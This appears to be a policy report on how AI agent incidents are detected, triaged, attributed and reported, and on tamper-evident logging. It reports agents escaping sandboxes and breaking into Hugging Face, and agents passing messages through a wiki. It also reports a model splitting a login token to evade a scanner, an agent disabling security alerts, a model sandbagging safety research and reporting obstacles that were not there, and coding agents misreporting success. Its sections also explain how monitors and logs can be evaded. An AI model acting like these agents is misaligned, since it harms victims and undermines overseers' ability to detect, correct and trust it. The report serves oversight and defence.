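A monitor can be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alert. To use invented figures, suppose a developer has 10 million agent runs a day, of which 10 involve something serious. Its monitor catches 99% of the serious runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.9 serious runs and about 10,000 harmless ones a day, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct.

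Now suppose that a second check, applied only to the flagged runs, confirms 95% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, and that its errors are independent of the monitor's.

| Per day | Monitor alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Serious runs flagged | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Harmless runs flagged | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.1% | 9% |
| Serious runs missed | 0.1 (one every 10 days) | 0.6 (one every 1.7 days) |
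| Staff time at 30 minutes an alert | About 5,000 hours | About 55 hours |

The developer would need about seven people working eight-hour shifts with the second check, and more than 600 without it. OpenAI's rule, which allows 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, could work with the second check but would be unlikely to work without it.

But the second check also discards one real case in twenty, so missed cases rise sixfold (fourth row). This matters less if an incident involves many runs, as the Hugging Face attack did, because the system needs to catch only some of them. For rare and serious signs, such as an agent using a decoy password, the developer can skip the second check and page someone directly.

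The checks' independence from each other matters more than their accuracy. If neither has information about an evaluation's purpose, a legitimate hacking exercise looks like an attack to both. The second check may then confirm half of the false alarms instead of 1%, which would leave 5,000. Giving the second check different evidence helps. OpenAI's later layers do this by looking up the evaluation's purpose and, in sensitive work, consulting network logs.

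If the second check takes five minutes and the developer runs the checks in parallel, each real alert arrives five minutes later. An agent can do harm in that time, so the developer could automatically pause each flagged run during the check. In the example, this would briefly pause about 10,000 of the 10 million runs, a small disruption unless the work is very sensitive to interruption. OpenAI has used a monitor that can pause an employee's session and prompt the employee to look at it, and has been tuning the system to interrupt people less often.

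Better-behaved models make this problem worse. If the number of serious runs fell from ten a day to one, only one alert in 10,000 would be real, and staff would have even more reason to expect the next alert to be false. A developer therefore has to keep improving its monitors as its models improve.

### The people who receive the alert

The responders on 27 June had an innocent explanation for the activity, since a hacking test is expected to produce things like port sweeps. But tracing the activity to the test didn't show that the agents were staying within their limits.

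The same mistake is possible under the August rule. A tired responder could call an alert a false positive because it came from a known evaluation, and the run would continue. OpenAI should define a false positive more narrowly, as a case in which the agent did nothing outside its permissions, which would have excluded the port sweep.

People sometimes notice anomalies that never trigger an alert. The team that saw the message board in May needed somewhere to report it, and someone who could connect it with the later alerts. OpenAI's August plan covers sightings by employees as well as by monitors, and its proposed triggers for escalation include unauthorised coordination between agents. If this works, an employee who sees something similar will no longer have to judge alone whether it matters.

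Such a route would be useful even if the monitors were excellent. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of how its researchers noticed that Astra was abandoning working solutions and adding unnecessary steps in safety work. The monitors didn't flag this as misalignment. In a follow-up test, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when a coding task was presented as safety research, compared with 16% when a matching task was presented as capabilities work. A researcher who uses a model every day can notice that it is performing unusually badly, which is hard to see in a single transcript.

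The person with authority to stop a run should be someone who does not need its results. When OpenAI's monitor paused a session with the long-running model, the employee using the model could dismiss the alarm as false and continue. This is reasonable for small matters, since the employee knows what they asked for. But an employee with a deadline has a motive to click "continue", so someone else should decide what to do about a suspected escape. That person must be free to act as Anthropic did in July, when it stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of its review.

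Someone also needs to be responsible for deciding when to restart. In July, agents were back on the internet within about a day of OpenAI resuming its cyber evaluations. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. Approving a restart should probably require more evidence than pausing, because a needless pause wastes some hours of work, while a premature restart can repeat the whole incident.

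### Should models report problems themselves?

An agent that breaks out of its sandbox has the relevant information before any monitor does. A developer could give it a simple way to notify staff and train it to do so whenever it exceeds its permissions or finds that it can. Models sometimes disclose such things already. The model that split the login token wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner. A dedicated channel could have sent that remark to people whose job was to act on it.

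The evidence on whether models report honestly is mixed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted a test it failed to convert. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have had better information than the user who read the summary.

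Training can make models less deceptive. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. The share of tests in which o3 deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. Rare but serious failures remained, and the model may have behaved better partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

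Those gains don't automatically carry over to newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the safety research case, Astra also reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. Such false reports could lead responders to investigate the wrong problem.

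Developers should still build a channel for models to report their own anomalous behaviour, because an honest report can arrive sooner than any other warning. Staff should treat such a report as grounds for an alarm, but they should never cancel an alarm because the model has reported nothing or said that all is well. A model that hides an action from the monitors may also leave it out of its report, so self-reporting probably adds least in the most serious cases.

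The channel also has to work without the agent's cooperation, so an agent should be able to add alerts but not disable them. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

Models' reports should go to the developer's staff, who can compare them with the logs before telling anyone else. The Philadelphia tip showed how easily a model's invented account can reach the police when no person checks it first, though the tip wasn't an attempt to report a problem.

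## Channels: how reports reach developers, authorities and those affected

Outsiders noticed several of the 2026 incidents before the responsible developer did, or at least before it said anything publicly. They included Hugging Face, the group that reconstructed the wiki episode, the people who exposed the RubyGems intrusion, and UK government testers. The security executive writing in TechRadar puts the true number of cases above 80, compared with the roughly 30 that developers had disclosed, and says that about half reached an outside party. On either count, many organisations had something to report and may not have known whom to tell.

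### Reporting to a developer

A person who finds an agent where it doesn't belong first needs to know where to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 64% had a channel for disclosing vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Companies that make models were the most likely to mention them.

People may not find a channel even where one exists. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, report that many researchers who study AI flaws did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which adds to the confusion. The same study compared 12 prominent reporting forms, including these five:

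| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through the bug bounty company Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content reports | Safety incidents in OpenAI's systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic, through the bug bounty company HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
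| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| OECD | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any AI system | 7 | 29 | No |

These forms suit people who test AI products better than people whose systems an agent has entered. For example, the moderator of the German wiki had a website full of strange posts. Neither of OpenAI's forms seems to fit that, because the moderator had not found a vulnerability in an OpenAI product or a harmful answer from a chatbot.

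Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the person reached it. A tester can supply all of this, but a victim usually can't supply any of it, so a form for victims should ask for the times of the activity, the network addresses it came from, the accounts it used, any files it left behind and whether it is still going on.

Longpre and colleagues built their own system, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It follows a 2025 paper on flaw disclosure by Longpre and co-authors, and both define flaws broadly. A flaw can be any behaviour that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit safety or security policy, which easily includes uninstructed actions by an agent.

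The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and stops, because merely possessing the material can be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The reporter can keep the report or send it to several recipients at once, chosen from dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases.

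The most valuable part of FLARE-AI's design is that it sends one report to many recipients, because a flaw often affects several companies' models. The study found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. But the published evidence on FLARE-AI comes from sessions with early prototypes, and nobody has yet shown that the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

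A form that is easy to fill in also attracts bad reports. Given the false tip to the Philadelphia police, a developer that opens a public channel should expect agents to use it too, sometimes by the thousand. The developer can sort reports automatically, but a person should look at any report that describes ongoing activity, even if it looks like spam.

Some outsiders also need legal protection. A victim can read its own logs without permission, and the wiki investigators used a public edit history. But a researcher who probes a model to see whether it will repeat a behaviour may breach the developer's terms of use and lose their account or be sued. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour against both risks for people who test in good faith, disclose responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive information. Testers would have to show afterwards that they had met these conditions.

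Developers can offer most of this now by publishing permission to test and a promise not to retaliate. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who traces an agent's activity into another company's server would still need that company's permission.

### Whose agent was it?

Before reporting to a developer, a victim has to work out which one to contact. Attribution means identifying the agent, model and developer that produced an action, but to get the agent stopped, the victim needs only the name of whoever is running it.

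Logs usually contain some clues. An IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, may belong to a company's own network but often belongs to a cloud provider with thousands of customers. An account name is weaker evidence, because anyone can type one. On the German wiki, the name "OpenAIResearcher" proved very little by itself, but visits from OpenAI's San Francisco network were much stronger evidence. In the Hugging Face case, the most useful clue was the name of an OpenAI server.

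GovAI recommends that governments require more reliable attribution of agents. One way to provide it is for operators to sign their agents' requests:

1. The operator creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. When an agent sends a request to a website, the operator's system uses the secret key to compute a signature from the contents of the request. It attaches the signature along with the operator's name, a run number and a contact address.
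3. The website checks the signature against the published key. If they match, someone with the operator's secret key signed exactly that request.

Signatures would have been most useful when agents made mistakes through ordinary web traffic. The State Department's website could have rejected visa forms from any agent whose signature identified it as part of a test. The tip to Philadelphia police sat unread in a spam folder, but a signature would have shown anyone who opened it that a company's agent had sent it.

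Signatures would have helped Hugging Face much less. An operator would normally add them at a gateway that all its agents' traffic must pass through, because an agent that signs its own requests could stop doing so. But OpenAI's agents got past the network controls, so their later requests might have carried no signature. Signing therefore works worst for escaped agents, the ones a victim most needs to identify. A missing signature would be suspicious only if nearly all legitimate agents signed their requests, which is a long way off.

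If an agent fetches a page through a shared outside service, the website's operator may see only that service's address and signature. If the agent logs in with a stolen password, the website's records identify the password's owner. The service or the owner then has to help trace the request to its source, and each additional step takes time.

Identifiers also raise a privacy problem when agents act for private individuals. If each person's agent had a permanent number, websites could recognise that person everywhere the agent went. The operator could instead issue a new number for every run and keep the list that links runs to users. A victim could then contact the operator without learning who the user was, but would depend on the operator to look up the run and answer honestly.

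Organisations that use agents can do more inside their own systems. TechRadar's contributor recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credential with narrow permissions, and criticises the federal guidance for leaving identity out of its list of layers to monitor. The criticism is fair, because when an agent uses an employee's account, the log records the agent's odd behaviour as the employee's, and an investigator may spend days questioning the wrong suspect.

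Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, go further and would record which identity was behind each tool call and whether the agent was using a person's permissions or its own. They would also record who first set the task, because one agent may pass work to another. Suppose a bank's agent asks a vendor's agent to check an address, and the vendor's agent breaks into a database to do it. The database's log would identify the vendor at best, and only a record of the delegation would connect the break-in to the bank. The researchers gathered these requirements from 23 experts with attacks on agents in mind, but they note that the description of the agent could also be useful when the agent itself causes the incident.

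Victims and developers can match evidence by hand without a new standard. A victim could send every large developer the times of the activity, the addresses involved and a few distinctive strings of text from its logs, and ask each to search its transcripts. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts shows that this is feasible. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact three days before they compared evidence, and a standing procedure for such queries might have led them to compare it then.

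Matching would fail if the developer had deleted the transcripts or answered falsely. A victim may also be reluctant to describe its weaknesses to half a dozen companies, though a national cyber agency could reduce this problem by passing on the query without naming the victim. This seems like the best option for the next year or two, with signed requests as a longer-term project.

### Open-weight models

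Neither method works well when the agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The company that trained the model normally receives no transcripts and cannot switch it off.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab, describes a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers. They showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that "adapts its strategy as it spreads from one device to the next". Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the escape of OpenAI's agents. A demonstration is less alarming than a real break-in, but their concern about response is reasonable, because OpenAI could at least shut its agents down.

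They conclude that incident reporting should cover everyone involved in supplying and running an agent. These parties can do quite different things:

| Party | What it may see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Person or company running the agent | The full record, if they kept one | Stop the agent |
| Cloud or hosting company | Unusual traffic, complaints from victims | Disconnect the machine |
| Maker of the agent software | Error reports, if users send them | Issue a safer version |
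| Company that trained the model | Almost nothing | Warn users and change the next version |
| Victim | The effects on its own system | Block the agent and share what it found |

The first party may be a criminal or someone who doesn't know that an agent is running on their machine, so a duty on them alone would miss the worst cases. Cloud companies are a better place to start because they have customer records and complaints staff, and can act within hours. They still couldn't reach an agent on a home computer.

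Matias and Zhang also object to laws that select models by the computing power used in training, as New York's RAISE Act does. They would instead consider how autonomous an agent is, where it operates and which tools it has. These criteria are a better guide to danger, but regulators would find them harder to apply, because a harmless downloaded model can gain access to somebody's bank account within hours. By early 2026, according to the memo, half of the agent tools that people downloaded could operate in unconstrained environments. Regulators could not enforce a reporting duty on every user of such a tool, but a duty on companies that sell or host agents might work.

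If the model runs on an infected machine, investigators may be able to identify it by comparing its files with published ones, although further training changes the files. Identifying the model wouldn't tell them who launched the agent. A useful report would resemble a warning about ordinary malware, with signs that other people can search for and instructions for removing it. National cyber response teams already distribute such warnings, and they are probably a better first recipient for reports about open-weight models than any AI regulator.

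### Where developers send their reports

A developer that knows its own agent was responsible has a choice of recipients, some of them compulsory.

| Channel | Who reads the report | What it asks for | What is known of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The Commission's supervisors of general-purpose AI, and national authorities where applicable | Dates; harm and who suffered it; chain of events; model; evidence of its involvement; the developer's response; what authorities should do | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face and wiki cases |
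| California | Office of Emergency Services | Date; why the incident qualifies; a short description; whether it involved internal use | Officials said the Hugging Face case did not qualify |
| US voluntary route | AI centres at NIST and the NSA; CISA takes reports of cybersecurity incidents | What the agent did without permission, and why | The agencies have released no figures |
| White House task force | A committee under Emil Michael is designing the process | Undecided | Anthropic contacted the task force in October, before any process existed |
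| US–China channel | Unannounced | Unannounced | The two governments were still developing it in mid-November |

The EU's list, from the Code of Practice, is the most useful of these to someone who has to act. It includes the developer's recommendations for what the authorities should do, and the developer often knows best which passwords to cancel or which software flaw to repair. But the list has no specific fields for what distinguishes an agent from other software. Pustozerova and colleagues would add the tools the agent could use and those it used, its memory, its messages to other agents, and how much freedom it had, both formally and in practice. Without such details, the AI Office could learn that an agent broke into a server and still not know whether a person had approved each step.

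California's reports are short, so the emergency office has little to compare across incidents. The law also requires the office to take reports from the public, so a victim could report there without knowing whose agent was involved, although the narrow definition of an incident makes this less useful. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary, which should show whether anyone is using the system.

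According to National Law Review, the US agencies want voluntary reports to focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, rather than only on which systems it compromised. NIST and the NSA could learn a lot from such reports about how agents fail. But this focus is poorly suited to getting urgent help, because the explanation is usually the last thing a developer can work out. An agency that wants to stop an intrusion should collect the basic facts first.

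The voluntary route also splits reports of one event between recipients. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their departure from instructions fell to the AI centres and the intrusion to CISA. TechRadar's contributor advises victims to report such an event as an ordinary intrusion to CISA, the police, their industry's information-sharing group and any platform the agent abused. This is sensible advice for victims, but unless somebody links the reports, the government could hold two files on the same incident without anyone having read both.

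### The White House process

The Super Intelligence Force started demanding incident reports before it had decided how to receive them. Anthropic's accidental visa applications prompted the task force's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

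At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes three committees: one on reporting and response, led by Michael; one on critical infrastructure, led by the head of the government's personnel office; and one on law enforcement and responsibility, led by the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The White House wants Michael to develop ways for companies to give "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules) and other issues.

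This list mixes very different events. People jailbreak chatbots all the time, and if a developer reported every attempt, its reports of escaped agents would be hard to find among them. Michael's committee will need to set a threshold for reporting, and it could save time by adopting the definition of a control incident that three federal agencies published the day after the meeting.

Reporting may also become mandatory. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, cited the visa case as a reason to consider compulsory reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Until Congress acts, the process depends mainly on the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump called "morally binding".

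The task force has 120 days, until February 2027, to make its recommendations. A reporting channel has to outlast the body that designs it, so Michael's committee should place the channel in a permanent agency with staff on duty at night. The choice of agency will affect what companies are willing to report, since the task force includes officials who can bring cases against them.

### The US–China channel

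An agent that escapes from an American company could end up in a Chinese network, or the reverse. The victim might take the intrusion for a state attack, especially if the agent is good at hacking and nobody claims it. A quick message between governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

Shortly before the September summit in Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted "an incident line" for constant communication. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, the next step was to agree on shared protocols for threats such as uncontrollable autonomous agents and non-state groups with cyber or biological weapons. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed after the summit that the two countries would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the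 US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes a direct alert channel for serious incidents involving each country's models. The channel was still under development on 12 November. Neither government appears to have announced who will answer alerts, what an alert must contain or how serious an incident must be to warrant one.

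An essay on the EA Forum, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, argues that if an incident may have a foreign connection, officials should use a pre-agreed channel to exchange limited evidence and clarify intentions before they publicly blame anyone. In a very short first message, they could say that an agent from their country may be in a specific network, that nobody ordered it to go there, how to block it, and who will take the other side's call.

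Even to send that message, a government must reveal to a rival which network is vulnerable and admit that a domestic company has lost control of a model. The recipient may also suspect that "our agent escaped" is an excuse for spying. Technical details that the recipient can check in its own logs would help, as would a history of honest messages about minor incidents. The two governments should therefore use the line for drills and minor incidents before they need it for a major one.

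An international hotline also can't pass on information that neither government has, so its speed depends on the domestic channels that supply it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took weeks to recognise what its agents were doing, and a hotline would have carried no warning during that time.

### Reaching the people affected

Attempts to notify affected parties often fail for mundane reasons. OpenAI's warning to Australia went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and Anthropic was still trying to reach one of its models' victims when it published its account in July. Neither developer had a contact who was expecting such a message.

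TechRadar's contributor tells organisations to make themselves easy for AI companies to find and to include notification terms in every contract with an agent vendor. Contracts help customers, but many of the victims in 2026 had no relationship with the developer whose agent reached them. Organisations without such a relationship can still publish a security contact. Many websites already do this in a file called security.txt, which a developer's staff or software can look up in seconds.

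The contact should be a role with someone on duty, since a named individual may be on holiday or may have left. When the contact is at a government agency, the developer should also copy the national cyber centre. If each contact has a 30% chance of leaving a message unread for a day, and the contacts are independent, the chance that nobody reads it that day is 9% with two contacts (0.3 × 0.3) and about 3% with three. Contacts aren't fully independent, because they are all short-staffed on the same public holidays, but adding a second recipient takes almost no effort.

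Companies that could be affected need their own plan for communicating about an incident. A readiness checklist from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, covers whether a company would know whom to call, what to request and what it owes its own customers if a vendor's internal test breached its systems. The company should at least ask when the agent was active, what it reached, which credentials it saw and whether it has stopped.

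Clayton wants developers to help affected organisations as well as notify them. According to MeriTalk, he said the task force immediately told Anthropic to assist those organisations and help patch their systems. A small organisation may badly need such help. Others will be reluctant to let the company whose agent broke in access their servers again, so the developer should offer assistance and let each organisation decide whether to accept it.

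### Duplicate reports and common formats

A serious incident can produce a dozen reports, since the developer may write to authorities in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington and to several affected parties, while each victim reports to its own authorities. Participants in NIST's May workshop asked for common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk reported that NIST plans to examine what AI incidents require beyond its existing guidance.

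The OECD's form is a reasonable starting point. Only seven of its 29 fields are compulsory, and in the comparison by Longpre and colleagues it covered more kinds of information than any of the other 11 forms. But it is better suited to learning from incidents than to responding to an emergency, and it uses the OECD's categories of harm, which don't translate neatly into those of other databases.

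Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing narrative text with standard categories, mainly to protect privacy. Standard categories would make reports easier to count and compare, but they could hide new kinds of failure. For example, no category drawn up before 2026 would have covered agents that used an inactive wiki to pass each other answers. A common format therefore needs at least one free-text field for a plain account of what happened, which the recipient can keep confidential.

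It also needs a shared incident number. The first party to report would receive a number and pass it on, and everyone who later reported the same event would quote it. Authorities could then connect a victim's logs with a developer's account and avoid counting one break-in as five. If a victim and a developer each reported before knowing about the other's report, an official could merge the two numbers.

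A shared format doesn't remove the separate legal duties. FLARE-AI, for example, doesn't prepare reports for the EU AI Office or other regulators. California's law offers one way round this by allowing the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, but no such federal rule exists yet.

### One recipient or several?

A single central office would reduce the number of working relationships that reporting requires. Five developers that each report to eight authorities need 40 relationships, while a central office needs only 13, one with each developer and each authority. A central office can also spot patterns across companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic separately report agents that leave messages for each other, an office that reads both reports is more likely to notice the pattern than two agencies that each read only one.

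The drawbacks of a central office are less visible but serious. If it holds every report on unrepaired flaws, it is an excellent target for spies, a danger of centralisation that Longpre and colleagues raise. It can also misjudge a case, with no other office to catch the mistake. California's officials decided that the Hugging Face intrusion was outside their law, and if theirs had been the only channel, no authority would have received a report that it was obliged to read. A central office within one government is poorly placed to receive reports about a victim in another country.

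Industry can't fill the central role either. The Frontier Model Forum runs an information-sharing scheme for its members but takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats of unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. A case where an agent strays from its task and files a visa application fits none of these categories very well. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how companies have used the agreement.

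The better arrangement is for the developer to file one form in one place, and for the system to immediately forward the relevant parts to each authority with a duty to act. Each authority would keep its own powers and judge the report independently, so a mistake by one would not stop the others from acting. The system should store as little as possible after forwarding, as FLARE-AI does by default, so that it is a less attractive target for attackers.

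The developer should warn affected parties directly, outside this system. Sending the warning through an official, who has to read the report, classify it and find the right contact, adds hours when the developer could simply telephone. The developer should ask the authorities for help only when it can't identify the affected party or nobody answers.

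## Logs that reveal tampering

A developer that reports what its agent did usually supplies most of the evidence too. The recipient then has to decide how far to trust records that the reporting company wrote, stored and could have edited. Four properties matter here, and phrases like "tamper-proof log" blur them:

- A record is authentic if it comes from the source it names.
- It is intact if nobody has changed it since that source wrote it.
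- It is complete if it leaves nothing out.
- It is true if events happened as it describes them.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of an agent's signed log that passes every check for later changes but may still be incomplete. The log lists three emails with attachments to people outside the firm. The firm's mail gateway, which all external email must pass through, lists four from the agent's account. The log alone cannot show whether the agent sent the fourth email without logging it, the log lost an entry, or a person used the same account.

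Cryptography is good at showing that a log is authentic and intact, but it can't show on its own that the log is complete or true.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Someone who keeps only the hash of a transcript can therefore check later whether the transcript has changed.

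A hash chain extends this to a growing log. Each hash covers one entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry(i))

H is the hash function, || joins two strings end to end, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Here is a log with three entries and invented four-character hashes. Someone later changes "a journalist" in entry 2 to "the client".

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the change |
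|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens the contract | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent emails the contract to a journalist | b94a | 03f8 |
| 3 | Agent ends its run | 52d0 | e617 |

The text of entry 3 is the same as before, but its hash is different because it depends on the hash of entry 2. Anyone who kept the original final hash, 52d0, can recompute the chain and find that it now ends in e617.

However, a person who can edit the log can usually recompute the later hashes too. The altered chain is then consistent, and only a copy of 52d0 held elsewhere exposes the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes controlling agents' permissions from a separate machine, acknowledges that its own log has this weakness. If a privileged user rewrites the whole table, the only way to detect it is to compare the table with an outside copy of its latest hash.

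### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain may require working through a large part of the log. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that proving one event was in a chain of 80 million might take 800 MB of data, whereas their prototype needed 3 KB.

They used a version of the Merkle tree. To build one, the logger hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. With four entries:

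A = H(hash of entry 1 || hash of entry 2)

B = H(hash of entry 3 || hash of entry 4)

root = H(A || B)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the logger supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the hash of entry 4 and A, along with entry 3 itself. The reader hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4 to get B, combines A with B, and checks that the answer matches the root. Doubling the log's length adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with 1,048,576 entries (2^20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

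Inclusion proofs would suit incident reports because they would let a developer disclose a log entry without revealing other customers' data or the rest of a confidential test. The developer could show an affected party the step in which its agent entered their system, and prove that this step belonged to a log whose root the developer had already published. But the developer chooses which entries to show, and an inclusion proof is no evidence that the surrounding entries are harmless.

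### Signatures, dates and published hashes

A developer can sign the root with a secret key. The signature shows that someone with the key approved that version of the log. It doesn't show that the log is true, because the developer, or a thief who has the key, could sign a false one.

A trusted timestamp adds a date from an outside service. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), clients send the service only a hash of the document, so the service never sees the document or needs to store it. The service adds the time, signs the result and returns it as a certificate. A dishonest service could still sign a false date for a client. To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta linked each certificate to the one before it. To back-date a document, the service would have to fit it into a series of certificates that other clients already held.

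A long enough chain of fake timestamp certificates could fool a challenger, and Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* demonstrated an attack by colluding parties. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed combining many documents into one tree and printing the day's root in a newspaper, because libraries would keep copies that nobody could quietly replace. The paper also explained how to renew an old timestamp before its method becomes insecure, by using a newer method to stamp the document and its certificate together. Renewal could matter for evidence that a court examines a decade later.

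A timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time. Suppose Anthropic had stamped its first internal note about the false tip in Philadelphia on 28 September, the date it gave for its discovery. The police could then be sure that the note existed by that date, but they couldn't rule out an earlier, unstamped note. Timestamps are therefore weak protection against a company that understates how long it has known about a problem.

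Write-once storage prevents files from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. This stops an agent or an ordinary employee from editing the log later, but a company can still write a false file, or keep two stores and show whichever it prefers. If software on ordinary disks enforces the rule, insiders with full control of the machine may be able to bypass it.

Once a company publishes its latest hash to an outside party, it can't change earlier entries without detection. It can still rewrite anything logged since, so a company that publishes hourly has up to an hour to alter an entry. It could also withhold a hash when something goes wrong, which *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists among the limits of its own design. A recipient that expects a hash every minute should therefore treat a gap as a warning sign. If the company loses or withholds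 the entries themselves, the published hash proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

### Different logs for different readers

An operator can also keep two logs. For example, a developer could send one series of signed roots to the EU's AI Office and another to the company whose systems the developer's agent entered. Each log is consistent, so neither recipient can see anything wrong with the one it has.

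Part of the answer is a consistency proof, which shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger is completely untrustworthy and require it to produce such proofs on demand. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, work through a small example. (Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs in which anyone can look for website security certificates that should not exist.) Their log grows from four entries to seven. The old root already summarises the left half of the new tree. If C is the hash that summarises entries 5 to 7, then:

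new root = H(old root || C)

The logger sends C, and a reader who kept the old root does the calculation. If the logger had changed any of the first four entries, it could not find a value of C that gave the right answer. Other log sizes take more hashes, but 21 are always enough for a log with 1,048,576 entries.

These proofs work only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that whoever runs a log can safely tamper with an entry if they know that nobody will check it.

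A consistency proof also can't reveal what the logger has shown to other people. Laurie and colleagues admit that a logger can defeat their checks by showing readers different versions of the log. Readers can catch this by comparing the signed roots they have received, and if two conflict, they have evidence the logger can hardly deny.

Independent witnesses can compare roots for everyone. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new root only after checking that it extends the roots the witness signed before. Under *tlog cosignature*, a current specification, a reader can require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before trusting an inclusion proof.

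That minimum depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Let n be the number of witnesses, f the number who might cheat, and k the number of signatures that a reader requires. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting versions, but a dishonest one may sign both. The two versions can therefore collect at most n + f signatures between them, and they need 2k. The logger can't get both accepted if

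2k > n + f

If up to three of 15 witnesses might cheat, readers should require ten signatures. The 12 honest witnesses can supply these even if the other three refuse to sign.

When Transparency.dev described the witness network, custodians held 15 devices, but one organisation operated the network. If that organisation could control all the devices, f would be 15 and no minimum would be safe. For AI logs, a mixture of rival developers, outside evaluators and a national cyber agency would be better, because they have little reason to cheat together. They would see only hashes, so the developer would not have to reveal secrets. The developer could also use existing public tools for such logs, which Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, says already work together.

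Witnesses don't check whether the entries are accurate, and they can't notice an event that nobody logged.

### Events that never enter the log

Zhao proves that no amount of cryptography can make up for a missing entry. Consider a firm's claim that a person approved every email its agent sent, and two possible histories:

- The agent sends emails a and b, both with approval, and logs them.
- The agent sends a and b with approval, then sends c without it, and logs only a and b.

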